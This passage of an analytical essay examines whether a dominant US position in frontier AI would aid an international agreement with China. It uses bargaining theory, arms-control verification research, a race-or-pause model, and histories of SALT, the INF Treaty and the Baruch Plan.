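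How government control has grown may matter more for later sharing than the fact that no project has been launched. In all of these plans, the United States decides to launch a project, which would give Congress and the allies a chance to write terms into a statute or a treaty. In 2026, control grew instead through an executive order, an export letter and a contract clause. Each gave officials more power over frontier AI without requiring anyone to consider what other countries would get in return.

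## Does a stronger position make a rival more willing to agree?

Aschenbrenner's plan for China depends on negotiating from strength, which means gaining a clear advantage first and then offering the rival terms. An advantage tends to win the leader better terms, but it does much less to make an agreement possible, and it gives the rival reasons to act before the leader gains it. The Cold War record is mixed. The Soviet Union rejected American offers while it was far behind and accepted limits once it had nearly caught up, but American weapons programs also gave it something to bargain for.

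### Why rivals fail to settle

The standard theory comes from the political scientist Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each state, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

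More generally, if state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. If A becomes stronger, p rises and the whole range shifts in A's favor. The width of the range stays at c_A + c_B because it depends only on the costs of fighting.

Fearon asks why states fail to find or keep a deal that is better than war, since one nearly always exists. One reason is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep the terms once it is stronger.

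He gives less weight to the idea that some prizes cannot be divided, since states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that disputes over seemingly indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. This matters for AI because control of superintelligence can seem indivisible. Two governments could in principle share control, but each would have to trust the other not to seize it.

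### An illustration

In an invented example that illustrates the theory, control of advanced AI is worth 100, and racing for it carries a 20 percent chance of destroying everything.

| | Even odds, 20% danger | Leader at 90%, 20% danger | Leader at 90%, 5% danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader expects from racing | 40 | 72 | 85.5 |
| Rival expects from racing | 40 | 8 | 9.5 |
| A deal saves | 20 | 20 | 5 |
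| Rival's possible share in a deal | 40 to 60 | 8 to 28 | 9.5 to 14.5 |

Suppose two sides are racing for a prize worth 100, and the race destroys 20 of it, leaving 80 for the winner. At even odds, each side expects 40 from racing. If the leader's odds rise to 90 percent, it expects 72 and the rival expects 8. A deal saves 20 in both cases, so the leader's strength changes the terms of a deal but not whether one is possible.

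But the rival can foresee this. Its best share later is 28, because the leader would rather race than accept less than 72. That is below the 40 the rival expects from racing today, so it has reason to act before the lead grows. It could race harder, steal the leader's models, sabotage data centers or, at worst, start a war. The leader might try to prevent this by promising the rival 45 later. But once its odds of winning had reached 90 percent, the leader could expect 72 from breaking the promise and only 55 from keeping it.

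Fearon derives a general condition for this. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its higher chance from the next period onward, c the declining state's cost of war, and δ a number between 0 and 1 for how much both states value the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Roughly, a declining state attacks a rising one if the power it expects to lose is large compared with the damage it would suffer in a war. The rising state can offer generous terms now, even everything in dispute, but one good period may not make up for all the worse ones that follow.

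This can happen even if the declining state fears only the peace it would have to accept later, not an attack. German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it would keep the promise once Austria could no longer resist. Fearon claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to take the risk, not that it caused the war by itself.

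By Fearon's reasoning, Aschenbrenner's proposed promise not to interfere in China's affairs would come too late to affect what China had already done, and it would not be believable if made earlier.

Fearon argues that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because that may keep its rival from attacking. European states that won territory used to do something like this by letting their neighbors make gains too. In AI, the leader would share chips, models or a veto while its lead was still small. Under this theory, a leader has a much stronger selfish reason to share early than late.

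The same problem applies to the leader's demands on the rival. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more. If the Chinese government shut down its AI program in return for benefits, it would give up its main way of making sure the benefits continued.

A lead helps in bargaining only if the rival can see it. In the illustration, suppose American officials put their odds at 90 percent while Chinese officials think the odds are even. The Americans then want at least 72 and the Chinese at least 40. Together that is 112, more than there is to divide, so no deal is possible.

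Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were confident of victory and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese knew more about both armies than the Russians did, but they could not prove it without revealing how they planned to fight. A secret AI project would have a similar problem, because evidence that convinced a rival of its lead might also help the rival catch up.

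### When the lead makes racing safer

Aschenbrenner expects a long lead to allow time for caution. That is a good reason to want one, but it weakens the leader's reason to share. If a long lead cut the danger from 20 percent to 5 percent, a deal would remove only a 5 percent danger, so the leader would have less reason to offer one. The rival's best possible share would fall to 14.5 percent. The rival could restore some of the danger by threatening the leader's data centers or using its own nuclear weapons, but a settlement reached that way would result more from the rival's remaining strength than from the leader's advantage.

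In 2026, some people who expect one country or coalition to become militarily dominant argued that the winner should then wait a long time, perhaps a century, before building superintelligence, because with no rival left to fear it would have no excuse for rushing. They would prefer an agreed pause much earlier and propose this only if that fails. AI systems that only have to keep the peace and prevent others from building superintelligence would have a fairly narrow job, much easier than making superintelligence itself safe.

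Asking a winner to pause is sensible, but nobody could make the winner do it. Supporters of the pause accept that people who had just won by building ever more capable AI would be tempted to continue. The prospect of a pause would also do little to persuade the rival to cooperate beforehand, since the rival would have lost any say by the time the pause began.

### A model of when states would pause

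The illustration values the destruction of everything at zero, the same as losing the race outright. Governments might think it far worse, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that allows for this. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses is slower but safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W measures how much the winner gains over the loser. Loss of control reduces each state's payoff by C, which can be greater than 1.

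Pausing in this model does not end the contest. If both states pause, the one that is ahead will still probably win, only more safely. This is why a state that is behind has more reason to keep racing. Each state is willing to pause, provided the other does, if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (its own chance of losing) − 1

B, the speed gained by racing, equals 0.15 divided by σ, which measures how uncertain the technology is. A similar condition determines whether a state would pause even if the other raced. The results below apply these formulas to two sets of odds, for a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

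| Cost of losing control (a safe win = 1) | Even odds | Leader at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.0 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, rival races |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, rival races |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A big lead can therefore either hinder or help agreement. It hinders because the rival has little to lose by gambling, so the danger has to look more than twice as bad before the rival will pause. But if the danger looks worse than 3.7, the lead helps. The leader can then pause whatever the rival does, so neither has to trust the other to pause at the same moment. This is probably the best theoretical argument for negotiating from strength, but it applies only if both governments are very afraid of losing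 control.

Sharing the benefits would also help. If the rival believed a promise that lowered W from 1 to 0.7, it would pause at a cost of 2.3 instead of 3.7. But making that promise credible is the commitment problem again.

The model simplifies by assuming that the two states choose once, agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and have no internal politics. The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and Biden's executive order. That order has since been revoked, and most of the other evidence is about Western opinion. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

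### Inspection that exposes the inspected

Even two frightened governments would each want to check that the other had paused. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why checking is so difficult. It begins with a version of Fearon's puzzle of why states spend huge sums on arms when they could agree on the same balance of power for much less. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this spending, since a state can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in.

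Inspectors see more than whether a state is complying. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by breaking the deal and using what it learned. If no amount of openness meets both conditions, the two states will not reach a deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. It adds a commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore a weakness it has seen.

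Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. The other side would notice cheating at once and respond as it would have to open arming without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This challenges Aschenbrenner's objection that an early AI treaty would fail because breaking it would be so valuable. It does not fully answer him, because a country that had stopped its own AI work for years might respond more slowly than one that had never stopped. Coe and Vaynman also expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and look nothing like civilian goods. Data centers would have the same problem.

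Strength can make the trade-off worse. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States was far stronger than its rival and wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Iraq had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security, which was also responsible for hiding the weapons programs. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while it was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, so he had good reason to think that full inspections could get him killed. The United States took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003. The sabotage that Harris and Harris propose would give China a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

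The trade-off also depends on who runs the sites. Inspections are riskier for a country whose military owns the sites and keeps other secrets there than for one where civilian firms own them and a free press already reports much of what happens. By this reasoning, moving frontier AI from company data centers to a classified government site would make it harder for the United States to accept foreign inspectors. Leaving AI in private hands poses a milder form of the problem, since companies guard trade secrets and already run some models inside classified systems.

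### Missile defense and the 1972 accords

In 1964 the United States was well ahead in nuclear missiles and proposed that both sides freeze their forces at existing levels, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections and also objected that a freeze would leave it permanently behind, as Coe and Vaynman note in an appendix to their paper. President Johnson then proposed limits on antiballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The Soviet Union rejected that too, and agreed to talks only when Johnson was about to leave office.

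By then the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, reports another historian's view that Soviet leaders wanted to use their growing power to gain diplomatic influence and prestige. If so, they waited for better terms, as bargaining theory would predict of a weaker state that expects to catch up.

President Nixon believed in negotiating from strength. He wanted Congress to pay for a missile defense system so that he would have something to trade for a halt to the Soviet buildup. Some evidence suggests this worked. The Soviets mainly wanted to limit advanced American missile defenses, and in May 1971 the two governments agreed to combine an ABM treaty with some limits on offensive missiles.

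But Nixon's position was weaker than he wanted. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first part of his anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, and the vice president broke the tie. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018), Pentagon officials had wanted 12 ABM sites but concluded that Congress would pay for only two in the near future, so they began to support a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets accepted immediately.

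The Pentagon regretted the offer when it seemed that Congress might fund more sites. In 1971 it insisted on four American sites for every Soviet one, and the two delegations argued about this ratio for most of a year. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equality. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites. The treaty and a five-year freeze on missile launchers made up the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) accords. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers and the United States with more warheads.

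Historians and political scientists explain the accords differently. Cameron emphasizes Nixon's need for a diplomatic success during the Vietnam War and both sides' wish to keep a dangerous world under control. Maurer emphasizes a compromise between American officials who wanted a stable balance and others who wanted to hold the Soviets back until the United States could build something better. Coe and Vaynman point to spy satellites, which by then could count missile silos without inspectors. They think neither domestic politics nor the pursuit of advantage is enough to explain why agreements are so rare. None of these explanations depends on the United States being far ahead, and they fit together reasonably well, since satellites could have made a deal possible and politics could have made leaders want it.

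The officials who hoped for better technology also got a clause that let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. In 2001 the United States used the clause to give notice that it would leave the treaty and build missile defenses. A state that expected to become stronger had signed the deal but kept a way out, although the treaty lasted almost 30 years.

### The missiles in Europe

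The best Cold War evidence for negotiating from strength is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit targets across Western Europe. In 1979 NATO made plans to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. The first round of talks failed, and the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983. One type, the Pershing II, could reach Moscow within minutes. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in 1987, eliminating all of both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. Moscow had refused to scrap its missiles before the American deployment, when the United States had no comparable missiles in Europe to trade.

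However, the deployment at first made the Soviet delegation walk out, and much changed before the treaty. Maurer mentions the view that Gorbachev made large concessions because he was politically weak and wanted the domestic benefits of an agreement. Cameron adds that antinuclear protests in the United States and Western Europe helped move Reagan toward talks, so the leader of the stronger side was under pressure too.

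Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaty largely to a change in how both governments saw inspections. The United States originally demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, but dropped the demand partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in American weapons plants. American engineers then found a less intrusive method. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. A scanner at the factory gate could check the size of the second stage without anyone opening the canister.

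Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than endanger the country. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the politicians outvoted the chief of the General Staff, who had warned that foreigners would see how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions in Europe were.

American missiles may well have brought Moscow back to negotiations, but they could not have made inspections safe for either side. They also matched a Soviet force already in place and gave the United States nothing close to the decisive lead Aschenbrenner wants. The nearest precedent for such a lead is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945. During that monopoly, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under an international authority.

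## Did the American atomic monopoly help or hurt the Baruch Plan?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. In June 1946 it presented the Baruch Plan, which offered to give up its bombs at the end of a long process. A secret government project had put the country far ahead, and its government then proposed to share control with its rival. Supporters of nationalizing AI first have roughly this sequence in mind.

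The American monopoly probably hurt the Baruch Plan on balance. It gave Washington something valuable to offer, but it also led American officials to propose keeping their advantage until the last stage, and it gave Stalin a strong reason to want his own bomb. Still, the talks faced so many other obstacles that a fairer offer would probably have failed too.

### From Bohr's appeal to Stimson's covenant

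The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union before there was a bomb to bargain with. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell Moscow about the bomb project and open talks on international control, which meant placing atomic energy under an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written with AI in mind, note that Bohr's memorandum for Roosevelt called for a complete exchange of information but did not explain how verification would work or what would happen to existing weapons. Bohr left thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt came to see him as a possible security risk, and Churchill thought him close to "mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

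Nobody knows how Stalin would have answered. But Soviet spies were already collecting information about the Manhattan Project, so telling him it existed would have revealed less than Churchill and Roosevelt supposed.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of Washington's leading science officials, sent a memo to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that September. They thought other countries could catch up within four years, that the United States could not corner the supply of uranium, and that too much secrecy might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They wanted to share the science with every country, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organization do inspections. Their estimate was good, since the first Soviet test came four years after the first American one.

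Stimson kept changing his mind about what to ask of the Soviet Union in return for atomic cooperation. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to give Moscow no atomic information without a "real quid pro quo", such as freer domestic rule. By June 1945 he thought a deal on international control or on Eastern Europe might be enough. Around the time of the first test in July, he wanted to force the Soviet Union to liberalize before any cooperation. In September he accepted that it would never liberalize in exchange for cooperation, and instead proposed a "covenant" under which the Soviets would not build a bomb, and the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb.

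Stimson's covenant is close to what Aschenbrenner would offer countries that give up their own superintelligence projects. It contained no inspections or penalties, and some officials who heard him present it thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Stimson had demanded the most when the bomb was new, which suggests that a sudden advantage can tempt a government to ask for more than its rival will give.

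### Byrnes turns to cooperation

James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, at first took a hard line and expected the bomb to help him in negotiations with the Soviets. By the end of the year he had seen that it did not. He then adopted, with some changes, a plan that Bush had given him in November. It had three stages:

1. A United Nations agency would spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research in every country.
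2. UN inspectors would begin work while countries gradually exchanged information about raw materials and facilities, ending with the most secret practical know-how.
3. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

The State Department's version of the plan, by Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, let work on one stage start before the previous one was complete. This was a real concession, because under a strict sequence the Soviet Union would have had to satisfy Washington at each step before it got anything more.

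Byrnes took this version to Moscow in December 1945, where Stalin agreed to a UN commission to study the problem. The Soviets insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, which tied it to a body in which the Soviet Union had a veto (Wu, *The Baruch Plan*, Congressional Research Service, 1972). The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on January 24, 1946, without a dissenting vote.

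Byrnes had more trouble at home, where he had offended powerful senators by leaving them out and Truman was angry that the American proposal omitted key passages about stages. In Teaching American History's *Letter to James Byrnes*, Truman complains that he had been "completely in the dark" about the conference. Byrnes had to put the stages back within weeks. Under its founding resolution, the commission was to complete each stage successfully before starting the next.

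Byrnes's change of mind is some of the best evidence that the bomb didn't work as leverage, because he had wanted it to. A few months was arguably too short a trial, but Byrnes would have had less reason to offer to share the monopoly if it had won concessions in the autumn of 1945.

### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

In January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to chair a committee on international control. Its board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the writing. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the others the physics and led the drafting. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

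The consultants thought inspections alone would fail. The same uranium and many of the same processes serve both power stations and bombs, and rich uranium deposits were known in only a few places. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* includes their warning that as long as nations competed in this field, the danger of atomic war would be very great. They therefore wanted a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to do the dangerous work itself. It would

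- own and run all mining and refining of uranium and thorium;
- own and run every plant that could make material for bombs;
- do its own research, including research on atomic explosives, so that it would recognize misuse;
- license and inspect the safer work that countries could keep, such as medical research and power stations;
- spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that none would gain a big advantage if the system collapsed.

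This would have made cheating much easier to identify. An inspector in a national plant has to work out whether its owners secretly intend to build a bomb. Under the Authority, no government could lawfully run such a plant, so finding one would prove a violation. A government could still seize the Authority's plant on its own territory, but other countries would notice and have time to respond. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan to the UN, estimated that a country would need about 12 months after a seizure to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared secretly.

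The plan had technical weaknesses. It relied on "denaturing", mixing another form of the element into reactor fuel so that the fuel could produce power but not explode. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse this with enough skill and effort. Other scientists criticized the idea within weeks, and denaturing never provided the protection the consultants had hoped for. The plan also depended on uranium being rare. Summerscales notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Los Alamos, 2026) that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be much more abundant than expected, which made control of the mines unworkable. So even if Stalin had signed, the Authority might have lost control of the raw material within a decade.

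### Why the order of the stages favored Washington

The consultants wanted the Authority to begin by surveying and taking control of the world's uranium and thorium, because the rest of the plan would not work without this step. The United States would release some theoretical information during the talks and more once the Authority existed. The Authority would take over the American plants, the Los Alamos laboratory and the bombs later, on a timetable that governments would negotiate. The report did not say when the United States would stop making bombs.

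This order made sense to an engineer but gave the two countries very different risks. The Soviet Union's main secrets were how much uranium it had, where its facilities were and how far its scientists had got. It would have to reveal much of this early and could not take it back. The United States would keep its bombs and factories until late in the process, so it could leave at almost any point without losing much. The consultants told their American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic ..." (chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

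In March 1946 Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. When he presented the American plan on June 14, he kept the Authority but changed several terms.

Baruch's most prominent change was to add punishment. The consultants had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech, published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no country should be able to protect itself with its Security Council veto. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he gave mining and refining to private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. They describe the survey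 as a hidden American veto, since the United States could see the results and then abandon the process.

OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. On the survey, that seems closer to the texts, because the consultants had also put raw materials first. Baruch made the plan harsher, but he inherited the order of its stages from men who sincerely wanted the plan to succeed. He also said that bomb production would stop only when an "adequate system" of control was working effectively, but he did not explain who would judge whether it was adequate.

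Critics thought Baruch was wrong to insist that no country could veto punishment for breaking the treaty. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke it, the others' only serious response would be to threaten war, which they could do without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise on it.

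### Gromyko's plan and Wallace's two cards

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19 with a plan that nearly reversed the American one.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First step | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up late; their fate left vague | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
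| Dangerous plants | Run by the Authority | Run by the Authority | Left to national governments |
| Punishment | Not stated | Set penalties for violations | Set by each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | No veto over punishment | Veto over all atomic matters |

The United States wanted to know what the Soviets had before it disarmed, and the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm before it revealed anything. The Soviets proposed a ban, but Washington could not accept one without a reliable way to detect secret bombs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think the Soviets did not expect Washington to accept, and made the proposal for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American program.

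Truman's secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, told him in a letter on July 23 that the American plan was unfair. Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range aircraft and bases across half the globe. In Wallace's view, Washington was asking Moscow to show both cards at once and would then decide whether to continue the game. In an abridged version of the letter, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), he also asked how Americans would feel if only the Russians had the bomb and they had air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. He listed the continuing production of bombs and the tests at Bikini Atoll among the reasons other countries might doubt American talk of peace.

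Wallace wanted something in return for giving up the bomb, under a treaty that would fix the whole sequence of steps in advance so that neither side could stop halfway and decide whether to go on. According to *Wallace Again*, a newspaper report from that September on Papers Past, he favored seeking an accord even though the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had caught up. The letter had just become public, and on September 20 Truman demanded Wallace's resignation. Baruch and Wallace then quarreled. According to notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace blamed the deadlock on Baruch's "stern and inflexible" position.

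Wallace was right about the order of the stages. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* made the same complaint in its first long attack on the Baruch Plan, asking why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the process. But a better order might still not have satisfied Stalin.

### The vote in December 1946

The Soviet position shifted that autumn, at least on paper. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* follows the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On October 12 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his country looked bad because it seemed to oppose all verification. At the end of the month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, while Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the UN as a way to preserve the American monopoly. On November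 7 Molotov reported that the Americans were criticizing the Soviet proposals for not mentioning international control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later.

Stalin seems to have made this concession because of bad publicity, since the cables contain no sign that he was responding to the bomb. The concession was also limited, because inspectors under the Security Council would still have been subject to a Soviet veto.

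American officials had lost interest by then too. Truman had concluded by the middle of the year that concessions would not change Soviet foreign policy, and his negotiators mainly wanted to make sure Moscow took the blame for failure. On December 5 Baruch put forward his proposals for the commission's final report. At the end of the month, ten of the 12 members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko asked that same day for an early ban on atomic weapons, while the 85-page report recommended making a ban part of a wider treaty on control.

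Baruch left his post on January 4, 1947. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it was never adopted.

### How much leverage the bomb provided

Time reported in May 1946 that American officials saw the bomb as one restraint on Soviet power politics, and that Washington intended to "wait & see". They also worried that merely discussing international control would weaken that restraint while the talks lasted.

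The Soviet evidence points the other way. Stalin started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch's speech. He does not seem to have been very afraid of atomic weapons or an arms race, and he thought a large conventional army could make up for the lack of a bomb until he had one. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is a loyal diplomat's recollection, but it fits what Stalin did.

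The Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes Stalin's refusal partly to his being close to having a bomb. That is only loosely true, because in 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling with their first experimental reactor. Stalin turned the offer down even though he was far behind. As with the American offers of the 1960s, the weaker side preferred to catch up before accepting limits.

The monopoly also made American officials less interested in a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman believed in early 1946 that the monopoly would last a long time. Baruch and his team thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected American dominance to last for decades. These officials badly overestimated how well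 the United States would do without a deal, and a more accurate estimate might have made them more flexible.

Someone who believes in negotiating from strength could object that the United States was never really strong. It had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. It did not know where most of the Soviet atomic sites were, and the Red Army could have overrun much of Europe in response to an American attack. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a much greater advantage than the atomic monopoly gave the United States.

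In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb its atomic facilities. Generals and newspaper columnists also called for preventive war. Truman's government did neither, for reasons that included public exhaustion with war, a shortage of bombs and a lack of identified targets. The monopoly did not persuade a determined rival, but the effect of an explicit threat is unknown because the United States never made one. Stalin might have feared inspectors because a survey of his uranium and factories would have shown the United States what to bomb.

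The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, makes a different criticism, that Truman lost bargaining power by committing the United States to international control in late 1945 before getting anything in return. Truman could perhaps have won a concession on another issue in exchange. Stimson had already considered asking for Soviet liberalization or a settlement in Eastern Europe, but Stalin cared about both at least as much as he cared about the bomb.

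### Could it have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough, or nearly enough, to produce it. No schedule for carrying out the plan could easily protect both a country with atomic bombs and one without them. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have alarmed Stalin, who was determined to build his own bomb. Many powerful Americans were lukewarm or hostile to the plan, and the two countries were also quarreling over Poland, Germany, Iran and Turkey. Even a signed agreement might soon have broken down. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan.

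They think only much larger changes might have done so. One is parity in both atomic and conventional weapons, which would have made an equal bargain easier to find. This suggests that the American lead was too large for a deal. Another is a successful American attack on the Soviet program, or some other way of forcing it to stop, which suggests instead that the lead was too small for the United States to impose a deal. They also list a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior role, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, and leaders who worried far more about a long arms race.

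Historians disagree more about why the plan failed than about whether it could have succeeded. Shane Maddock presents the view that Baruch designed it as an obvious propaganda ploy, while others see a sincere but rigid proposal. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Wu, in a study for Congress, faults American officials for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and rejected only Baruch's version. If so, Baruch may have spoiled a small chance of agreement. But the Soviets would have had to go much further than cautious interest and let an international body own their mines, and Stalin continued work on the bomb throughout the talks.

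Oppenheimer thought Soviet refusal was an essential part of why the Baruch Plan failed, but he also blamed the American side, calling the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He would have preferred direct talks with Soviet leaders to a debate in a UN commission that had little real power.

Zaidi and Dafoe also draw more hopeful lessons. A plan that would have sounded absurd a few years earlier became official American policy, because the bomb frightened people and the war had made them willing to try new institutions. Scientists strongly influenced its contents, and some hard-headed officials supported it. But that support was fragile. Some officials mainly wanted to satisfy the public or protect their department, and many gave up at the first serious difficulty. Spy scandals in early 1946 turned opinion against sharing, and the fight over the Atomic Energy Act took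 up much of the scientists' time. Zaidi and Dafoe describe most of the policymaking as "muddling through", in which large decisions depended on vanity, retirements and poor information.

### What one case can show, and how AI differs

A single failure is weak evidence of how often such offers fail. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that one large shock could have produced a different outcome, so they recommend studying the decisions along the way instead of treating the final result as the main evidence. Those decisions show that a government with a monopoly can propose to give it up, and how easily it will arrange the terms to protect itself. However, the American side is much better documented than the Soviet side. And because governments ran every atomic program, the case cannot show whether private companies would have made agreement easier.

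Several of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list between atomic energy and AI would make an AI agreement harder. AI is already a major commercial technology with uses almost everywhere, and new developers can enter the field more easily. Its accident risks are subtler and probably harder to manage. States can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside and can control nuclear supplies without disrupting much industry. Both are harder to do with AI. People in 1946 had also just lived through a catastrophic war and seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas governments may have to decide about AI before it causes any comparable disaster.

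The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be their strategic value. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate, as Aschenbrenner also observed, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If they are right, the leading country would give up more by sharing AI than the United States would have given up in 1946, and a country that fell behind would have more to fear.

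Other differences favor international control of AI. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that they and their publics knew more about each other. The claim about interests looks less certain after the events of 2026, but American and Chinese researchers still know far more about each other's work than Groves knew about Soviet physics.

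They also wrote that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled atomic energy, and that AI research is much more open than atomic research was. Nationalization would reduce both differences. A classified American project would put the government in charge of the technology and keep its progress secret, as in 1945, so the Baruch Plan would be a better guide to what might happen next.

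## What did secrecy and the arms race do to later nuclear agreements?

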